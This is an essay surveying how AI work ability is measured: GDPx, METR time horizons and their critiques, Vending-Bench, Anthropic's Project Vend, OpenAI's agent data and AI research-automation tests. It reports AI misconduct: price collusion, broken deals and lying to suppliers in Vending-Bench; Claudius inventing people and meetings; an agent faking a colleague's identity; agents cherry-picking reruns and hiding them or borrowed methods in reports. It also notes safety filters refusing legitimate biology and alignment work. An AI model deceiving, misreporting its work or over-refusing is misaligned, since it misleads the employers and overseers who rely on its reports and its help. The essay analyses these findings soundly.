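Epoch chose both the tasks and the standard to suit its own work, so its results are weak evidence about accountancy firms or call centres. But they are probably a better guide to Epoch's own needs than any general benchmark, and other employers could use the same method on a few of their own tasks.

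### Testing the most valuable work

Newer tests differ in how they choose which jobs to include. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval and another broad test, Agents' Last Exam, for choosing fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They argue that the leading models are too expensive for much ordinary work, so tests of them should focus on fields where more intelligence is worth paying for.

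The GDPx benchmark has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and trading, but none from government or real estate. The best model scored 12% when GDPx came out on 1 November 2026. By the end of the month, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%. The designers wanted a test hard enough to separate future models, so a score near 20% doesn't show that AI fails at four-fifths of valuable work.

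Both models also lost points because safety filters sometimes block work on cybersecurity, biology or alignment (research on making AI do what people intend). Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking without those three fields. The original ranking matters to a customer who needs help with biology, because a refusal doesn't help them even if the model is capable of the work. Someone who wants to know how intelligent the models are has reason to prefer the second.

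### What the tests leave out

In GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, the agent receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. Human workers usually talk to whoever gave them the work. A designer may show a client two sketches before spending a week on either, because clients often don't know what they want until they see something they dislike. An agent that can't ask has to guess, so these tests may underestimate what it could do with a helpful client. They also don't measure whether it would ask sensible questions if it could.

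The tasks also leave out much of what an employee knows about the business. An employee who prepares a quote may know that the customer complained last month, or that the company is about to raise its prices. GDPval tasks include nothing like this. Private and confidential information was also removed from all three tests, which may have made the files simpler than real ones. Epoch comes closer by giving models about as much background as a new employee would have, but after six months that employee would have learned more than those few documents contain.

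The agent also has only one task at a time, while office workers have to put one job aside when another becomes urgent and remember to come back to it. Simulated businesses test this ability more directly.

Some GDPval tasks have become unrealistic with age. About 5% of the benchmark's tasks are set in a period that has since passed, such as an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model with web access can look up what happened, while the professional who wrote the original report may have had much less information.

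Brand and Burnham expect that models good enough to saturate these tests would change office work much as coding agents have changed programming. People would do less of the work themselves and spend more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results. Checking would take up more of the day even if mistakes became less common, because the models would produce so much more work.

People may also move on to parts of the job that nobody had thought to test. Ho gives the example of Epoch's podcast, for which the staff prepare questions in advance. If a model could write better questions than they do, the hosts would still have to understand the guest's answers and think of good follow-ups during the conversation.

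## How long a task an AI can finish on its own

The tests built from paid work report percentages, which mean little to a reader who doesn't know the tasks. In March 2025, METR proposed measuring a model's ability in a more familiar unit, the time a person would need for the same work. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time.

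METR's graph of these horizons is now among the best-known pictures of AI progress. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), the graph helped prompt calls to slow AI development from people such as the US senator Bernie Sanders and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR begins with a set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, uses 228, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that checks whether the result passes.

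Next, METR finds out how long each task takes a person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR has no usable human time for 29% of the tasks, so it relies on an expert's estimate for those.

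An agent then attempts every task alone, usually six to eight times, within limits on time and the amount of text it can produce. Each attempt either passes or fails. METR's staff check suspicious attempts for cheating before counting the results.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success, p, from the human time, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

This is a logistic curve, an S-shape, when drawn against the logarithm of t. METR chooses the two numbers h and β separately for each model, so that the curve matches its passes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the other horizon that METR publishes:

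80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two figures imply a β of about 0.8, which means that each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete roughly 23% of ten-hour tasks.

### What a two-hour horizon means

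A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not, as is often assumed, to how long the agent can run. An agent that succeeds is typically several times faster than the person, partly because it often writes code in one go and has less to look up. A developer can't lengthen the horizon by combining many small jobs. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

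The figure also applies only to the kinds of task in the set. About nine months after the original paper, METR published a list of the measure's limits by one of the paper's main authors. He reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but that those for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, because models interpret images poorly. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.

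METR compares agents with professionals who have never seen the project before and so spend part of their time learning how it works. Suppose a contractor needs two hours to fix a fault in an unfamiliar program, and the developer who wrote it needs 20 minutes. An agent that fixes it replaces two hours of the contractor's work but only 20 minutes of the developer's. A manager with an experienced team should therefore expect an agent with a two-hour horizon to handle tasks that would take the team less than two hours.

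Tasks at an AI's 50% horizon can differ widely in how often the AI completes them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who hands over the same few kinds of job each week could find out which ones the agent does dependably. Running the agent again helps only with jobs where its results are mixed.

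### Why reliability falls with length

Even an agent that rarely makes mistakes will often fail at long tasks if one mistake is enough to ruin them. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the other steps. Its chance of getting every step right falls just below 50% at 69 steps and to about 37% at 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰).

The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. If the agent's success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, it can take about 138 steps before its chance of finishing the task falls below 50%, twice as many as before. Catching and fixing half of its mistakes in time would have the same effect. This may be one reason horizons can grow so fast while the models' answers to single questions improve only slightly.

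The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple model of this kind for METR's data. In it, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% horizon is then a half-life:

chance of success = (1/2)^(t / h)

An agent that succeeds at half of 40-hour tasks would succeed at 80% of tasks that take about 13 hours, but would reach 99% only on tasks that take 35 minutes. A company that can accept only one failure in a hundred should therefore give it tasks no longer than half an hour, although it could give the agent a week's work if it could accept one failure in two.

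The constant rate is an assumption, and METR's published 80% horizons are shorter than it predicts.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate is constant | 80% horizon from METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 3 h 50 min | a little over 1 h |

Some of the difference may come from the logistic curve METR fits to its results. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains that the curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail one. Fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. METR showed this by changing Opus 4.6's record to a pass on every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered record was better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9,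 while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. With a constant failure rate, a 50% horizon of 9 hours would mean an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, so most of the difference disappears.

METR also tried a Weibull curve, used in survival studies, in which the failure rate can rise or fall as tasks get longer. Ord's model is the special case in which the rate stays constant. The Weibull curve predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the logistic one, so we can't tell from these data which shape is right. But GPT-5's results suggest that tasks of the same length have different failure rates. If every two-hour task carried the same risk, GPT-5 would pass all of six attempts at such a task less than 3% of the time, but it did so on about a third of them. Many failures on long tasks that look like bad luck probably happen because the model can't do those particular tasks.

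Critics disagree about whether the 80% horizons are too long or too short. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are about ten times too long, because tasks of equal length vary in difficulty and the hard ones shorten the horizon more than the easy ones lengthen it. METR's alternative curves for recent models mostly gave longer 80% horizons, up to twice as long. The METR researcher who listed the measure's limits calls the 80% figure something of an afterthought, and says that METR's curve, which has only two parameters, can't fit high and low success rates separately.

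METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. That researcher estimates that measuring one would take around 300 very different tasks at each length. Almost all of them would have to be free of faults, because if 2% were impossible to pass, no model could reach 99% and every 99% horizon would come out as zero. The 35 minutes in Ord's model is therefore an extrapolation that nobody has checked. The published horizons are of very little use to an employer whose work needs 98% reliability or more.

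### From minutes to half a day

Horizons have grown much longer in three years. The first five rows below come from METR's January 2026 task set. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave the figures for Opus 4.6 in March.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | METR's range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 min to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
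| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h |

Task length grew from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours in 35 months, a factor of about 200. That is nearly eight doublings, or one every four and a half months. METR found a doubling about every seven months over the longer period from 2019 to 2025.

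The measured pace of improvement depends partly on which tasks METR uses. When METR replaced its first set of 170 tasks with the current 228, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although METR had re-estimated only some of the models.

A few tasks can also change a model's horizon by hours. Without the roughly 15% of METR's tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few public tasks about making machine learning code run better. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and Opus 4.6 also does well at this kind of work in other tests. The high scores may therefore be fair, but a buyer still can't tell whether the model's horizon is closer to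 seven hours or twelve.

*how to game the metr plot* raises the possibility that a developer trained a model for the topics of METR's tasks, perhaps without meaning to. The topics were public, and METR's data held only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models of 2025 had their horizons. One reply to the post conceded that the current measurements are noisy and easy to game, but pointed out that the case for exponential growth also rests on the previous six years and on similar trends in other data. That seems right about the trend, but it doesn't help someone compare two new models. A METR researcher thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

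By spring 2026, METR's task set had few tasks that were too hard for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the set had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon graph and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

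### Whether an hour is a steady unit

On METR's graph, the step from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether both steps add the same difficulty for an AI. They analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. In METR's formula, difficulty is assumed to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human takes. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a curve that could take any shape as long as it never went down, and used the same curve for every system.

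The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult for the AI systems than one that takes two minutes. A slight improvement in a model can therefore move its horizon across most of that range, making the horizon appear to have grown tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian also tested the new curve and the straight line on results they had not used to fit them. The new curve predicted those results better, which is good evidence that the flat part isn't just an accident of fitting.

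They don't dispute the exponential growth. Their finding matters most for the early part of the recent trend. GPT-4, at about four minutes, is inside the flat stretch, so some of the increase from there to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour was easy to achieve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and every later model in the table are past the flat stretch, where a doubling means about the same for each model. They also found that, across the whole range, how long a task takes humans is a good guide to how hard it is for AI, and the method depends on this.

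The human times are uncertain too. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The times for the longest tasks are probably too high, since some of those tasks rank among the longest only because their times were overestimated. METR's rough correction for these errors would cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

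ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated how this uncertainty affects the final results. METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Counting these failures as evidence that a task is longer raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

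The doubling time holds steady because the same proportional error affects every model. If METR's times were all twice as long as they should be, horizons of one, two and four hours would really be half an hour, one hour and two hours, and each would still be double the one before. Only a percentage error that varies with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one such possibility, that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, their quick times would make the hard tasks look shorter than they are, and real progress would be faster than the graph shows. METR also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, the graph gives the wrong rate of progress for the models that people now care about.

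*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects to METR's fixed 50% success standard because people also fail more often as tasks get longer. It instead measures the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. Measured this way, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. Comparing models with people is sensible because an employer's alternative to an unreliable agent is a person who also makes mistakes. But METR's data are a weak basis for the comparison. If many testers failed for irrelevant reasons, the measured human success rates are too low, and models will seem to overtake people sooner than they do.

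### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals that a program can check. Most jobs have neither property, as METR acknowledges. Its original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and a later METR study found a large gap between the results of automatic tests and reviewers' judgement. A time horizon measured on messy tasks would therefore be a better headline measure of what AI can do at work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that the current one is widely shared as a sign that models may soon replace much of the office workforce.

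METR has practical reasons for its choice. People have to judge messy work, which is slow and expensive, and they don't always agree. A graph covering seven years also needs a consistent standard. METR's researcher adds that the main aim was to estimate the slope of the trend, which doesn't require perfectly realistic tasks. In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons were very different.

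The Transformer essayist doesn't accept that these other trends confirm the first one. In a reply published in Transformer, he points out that many of the human completion times in the other fields are also guesses, that the tasks are no more realistic, and that developers train their models heavily for all of them. Graphs that share the same faults are not independent evidence. The steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index, which people grade, is more independent evidence of fast progress. But length was a poor measure of difficulty there, since models did no worse on the longer projects. OpenAI found something similar with SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where the price of a job was unrelated to a model's chance of success. METR's researcher writes that he still doesn't know why.

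If task length doesn't predict failure in a particular kind of work, a manager can't use an AI's time horizon to decide which tasks of that kind are too long to delegate.

### Month-long projects and questions of judgement

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 had reached about half that by February, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. She also began to doubt whether the measure makes sense for work that takes weeks.

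Her reason is that long work is usually a collection of shorter pieces. In a month spent building an online shop, for example, one person can write the checkout while another works on the stock list, and a written plan helps them fit the parts together. Five people couldn't split the debugging of one failed test this way, because each action depends on the last. If most year-long projects are like the online shop, an agent that can reliably do two weeks of work might be able to keep a project of any size moving, with some copies of the agent managing others.

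Cotra thinks splitting a long project into small jobs for agents probably won't work completely. People on a project benefit from a shared understanding of the whole that isn't in the written plan, and dividing six months of work so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap to run and can do tedious work, so they can keep far more detailed records than people would. Agents had already written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), which would take a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, and both jobs came with unusually exact specifications. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, so that a bundle of small jobs wouldn't count as a long one.

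METR's assessment of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), examined the abilities of publicly available models that matter for speeding up AI research. It extended METR's tests to longer tasks and to tasks without a clear right answer. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America, which drew on an article in MIT Technology Review. The exponential growth continued on work that a program can check.

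Models did worse where the work called for judgement. According to the same account, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations the models designed useful. The second result is hard to interpret without knowing how often the staff would find a human colleague's first design useful. For comparison, the software maintainers in METR's earlier study turned down about a third of the changes written by people.

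The gap most likely comes from how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well for code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because months may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good, and even then people may disagree. This also casts doubt on the horizons themselves, because developers can train models on any task that a program can grade for METR, and a set of such tasks will tend to overstate the models' ability.

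Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who had criticised the use of professional exams to promote GPT-4, welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. Scoring an argument shouldn't take a person long, so the models are unlikely to have failed because of the task's length. A longer time horizon wouldn't show that they had improved at scoring arguments.

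## Managing many tasks over days and weeks

A time horizon describes one task at a time, but most employees have several, and how their week goes depends on how they manage them. For example, an office manager might have to book a venue, pay suppliers and hire a receptionist. She has to set priorities, such as booking the venue first because the price goes up tomorrow. She has to keep track of commitments, such as the dates she promised to pay suppliers, and remember earlier decisions so that she doesn't reopen the choice of venue every morning. She also has to notice her own mistakes, such as a double payment, and tell her employer truthfully what she has and hasn't done.

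An AI agent can fail at any of this because it no longer has the information it needs (memory), because it has the information but chooses badly (judgement), or because its scaffold lacks a tool that anyone in the job would need. These causes overlap, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window) and the scaffold controls what stays there. A poor result on a long test rarely shows which problem caused it. Better evidence comes from correcting one problem and observing how the result changes.

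### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, built Vending-Bench to find out whether agents can run a business for a long time without losing track of what they are doing. In the second version, as Epoch AI describes it, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. A model's score is its average final bank balance over five runs.

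In *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2, so it would run out of money after 250 days if it did nothing. It writes 60 to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) during a run, but its context window holds only about 69,000. It can therefore see roughly a thousandth of what it has written at any moment, and has to rely on notes and reminders for the rest.

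In the original Vending-Bench of early 2025, agents forgot orders, misread delivery schedules and sometimes went off on tangents from which they rarely recovered. Running out of room in the context window can't have been the whole explanation, because Andon Labs found no clear link between these breakdowns and the point at which the window filled up.

In a round published in summer 2026, three models ran competing vending machines on the same simulated street and could email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models soon began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far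 more than its rivals, and lied to suppliers.

Opus 5 pretended to cooperate while secretly lowering its prices, so it hadn't forgotten its commitments. The score measures only money, so a model gets no credit for keeping its word. (A human manager shouldn't have agreed to fix prices at all, because that is usually illegal.) A high balance is good evidence that an agent can stay on course for a simulated year, but weak evidence of whether a business could trust it to deal with suppliers. Agents could also trade much better. Andon Labs has calculated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the version with a single machine, although competitors on one street couldn't each expect that much.

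### A shop with real customers

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same thing with a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the office chat program, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded it would not hire Claudius.

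Many of the mistakes were bad business. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without doing any research. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

Claudius also had trouble sticking to decisions. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It had a tool for keeping notes, which gave it some way to remember the plan, but Anthropic lists learning and memory among the substantial problems of this phase.

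Its reports about itself could be false too. At the end of March it invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. In its notes, it later attributed its behavior to a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, a tool for setting reminders, and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

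One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. A procedure like this replaces some of the memory and judgement that an experienced shopkeeper would bring.

Adding a manager helped much less. Anthropic set up a second agent as chief executive to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds. On some nights the two agents had long conversations about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same model, which probably explains why the manager shared so many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses.

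Even in the second phase, Claudius was easily talked into bad decisions. Claudius and its manager were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids it. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them a job as a security officer at less than California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to employ anyone. Anthropic suspects that many such problems arise because models are trained to be helpful, and so act more like a friend than a business.

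The improvement between the phases is hard to attribute to any one cause because the model, tools and instructions all changed, and the staff had begun to tire of pressing for discounts. The stock list is the clearest case of a scaffold fix, since an agent that can always see the cost of an item is less likely to sell it at a loss. But no new tool would have corrected Claudius's mistaken belief that it could hire people.

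Office work involves more colleagues and more kinds of task than running a shop does. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere released in December 2024, simulates a small software company. It has shared files, a project planner and a chat system in which language models play the other employees. The best agents at the time finished fewer than half of the tasks. One agent couldn't find the colleague it needed to question, so it gave another user that colleague's name. This is a useful example of an agent creating a false record, but it is less useful as a guide to current ability because the models are now two years old.

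### Delegated work at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measures how the company's own researchers use coding agents, including the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Kind of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
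| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the type of work, with a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. The nature of the tasks is a plausible reason for the gap, though the figures alone don't establish it. Monitoring a run means watching for known signs of trouble, which an agent can do continuously. Serving code has to be fast and fit into a large existing system, so one oversight may be enough to make it fail.

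*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier edition from September, says that an AI agent investigated each case and judged whether the work had succeeded, rather than people grading the tasks by hand. OpenAI calls this agent an "agentic classifier". The company sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

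Leaving out the uncertain cases could change the measured success rate a lot. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, 30 have unclear outcomes, and agents complete 46% of the other 70 unaided, or about 32 tasks. The true success rate would be about 32% if all the unclear tasks failed and 62% if they all succeeded. OpenAI's September report doesn't give the share of uncertain cases, so the real range may be narrower or wider. The classifier is another source of error, given that an automated judge on the Remote Labor Index passed far more work than human graders did. An error that stayed the same from month to month would distort the monthly success rates more than the trend in them.

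Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. As they come to trust agents, they may delegate harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. But they may also have learned to avoid delegating tasks that agents do badly. Neither effect looks large enough to account for a doubling in seven months.

Researchers' requests often lack the clear instructions that METR's tasks have, which may be why OpenAI's 46% seems low beside the half-day time horizons that METR has measured. OpenAI's figure also counts any task in which a person stepped in as not completed unaided, even if the agent might have managed alone.

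Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report involved at least one human intervention. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and many researchers ran four or more agents at once. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The system OpenAI calls a "research intern" therefore does a growing number of separate tasks, while people do most of the managing and keep track of how the tasks fit together.

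Working this way can be expensive. The heaviest users' agents cost as much as $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*), far more than a researcher's daily pay. A success rate alone doesn't show whether the work was worth the money.

### Whole research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a whole project to manage. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and asked an agent to write its own paper answering it. Researchers who had written the originals then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference. Because the originals weren't public, the agents couldn't have memorised or looked up the answers.

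One question was about controlling the "personas" that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resemble its usual data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 for using the model and further credit for experiments. It could delegate work to other agents, keep a log and check its remaining time and money.

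The agents handled the engineering well, overcoming every technical obstacle except one bug in OpenClaw. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines, sent drafts to reviewing tools and collected the replies by email. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

Both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The reviewers found the experiments poorly chosen and the writing almost impossible to understand, but they thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches.

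Much of the trouble came from how the agents set priorities. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours and never changed direction again, although it had 110 hours left. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use it.

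The agents were better at finding faults than at acting on them. Each had a reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper, and across 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, whereas a person who received the same verdict ten times might have started again. Because both papers were bad, we can't tell whether the reviewing agent would have recognised a good one.

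The study covers only two papers, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Several members of the core team say they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Conference reviews are also unreliable. When one leading conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But scores of 1 and 2 are so low that a more lenient reviewer probably wouldn't have changed the result. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that others could check them.

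In the AI Village, a project of the organisation AI Digest, several models with their own computers share a group chat and pursue a common goal over days or weeks. In a related experiment there, the models tried to improve a language model through further training. Badly chosen data was again a main cause of failure, according to Kirgis and colleagues.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and no internet access. The measurable goal was to match SDPO, a recent method that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

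By a generous estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But the method slowed training, and part of its gain came from practices that the task didn't allow. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye estimate that it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Prime Intellect, a company that develops AI models, found something similar in its own experiments. No run produced a fundamentally new method, though the models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results.

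Two newer models did better on Epoch's test, but the SDPO paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so a lack of ideas can't have been the only obstacle for these models.

### Write-ups that claim too much

Both of the models that hadn't seen SDPO made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If such runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the trained model that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned the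 reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report didn't mention its own.

The reports also presented borrowed methods as new. GPT-6 Astra's report omitted that its method came from SDPO, although the model had searched the code for that name. The summary alone would mislead an employer in each case, and checking it means going through the experiments, which takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

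The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study behaved better. A review of their logs and code found no attempt to hide or misrepresent experiments. The agents began with ambitious claims but dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Five times, a helper agent made up or misreported a result, and each time the main agent, which had been instructed to double-check, caught it before the final draft.

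Different models and instructions may explain the contrast. The task probably matters too. Epoch's agents had a number to beat, and repeating a run is an easy way to raise it, but agents writing a paper have no such shortcut. One of Kirgis and colleagues' agents concealed nothing but still overclaimed. After a few failed attempts to build a detector, it argued that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer called a "huge leap".

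### Memory, judgement or scaffold

Changing the scaffold can greatly affect how much a model remembers. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports a case from ARC, a family of reasoning benchmarks, in which the official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped its older actions too. When testers kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. Someone watching the first run could easily have concluded that the model was bad at planning.

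Instructions can also get lost when older text is summarized. Kirgis and colleagues' agents acknowledged their instructions early on but later ignored them, so both papers ran over the conference's page limit and one agent never used its best reviewing tool. The researchers think the instructions were lost when the scaffold compressed older text. If they are right, showing the agents the rules again before each major step might fix much of the problem, as the checklist did for Claudius.

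Memory loss explains less about the choice of research direction. The OpenClaw bug forced one agent to restart its session 14 times and the other five times, and each restart lost some of the agent's accumulated context, but Kirgis and colleagues judged the agents' two papers about equally poor. This is weak evidence, because there were only two runs, on different questions. The unspent budgets are stronger evidence, because the agents could always check their remaining time and money, and often did.

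To test whether OpenClaw was at fault, the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and leaving almost nothing for the paper. It found real data, whereas the earlier agents had relied mainly on artificial examples, but it made no new contribution either. Two models in two scaffolds failed in much the same way, which suggests that the problem was the models' judgement rather than OpenClaw.

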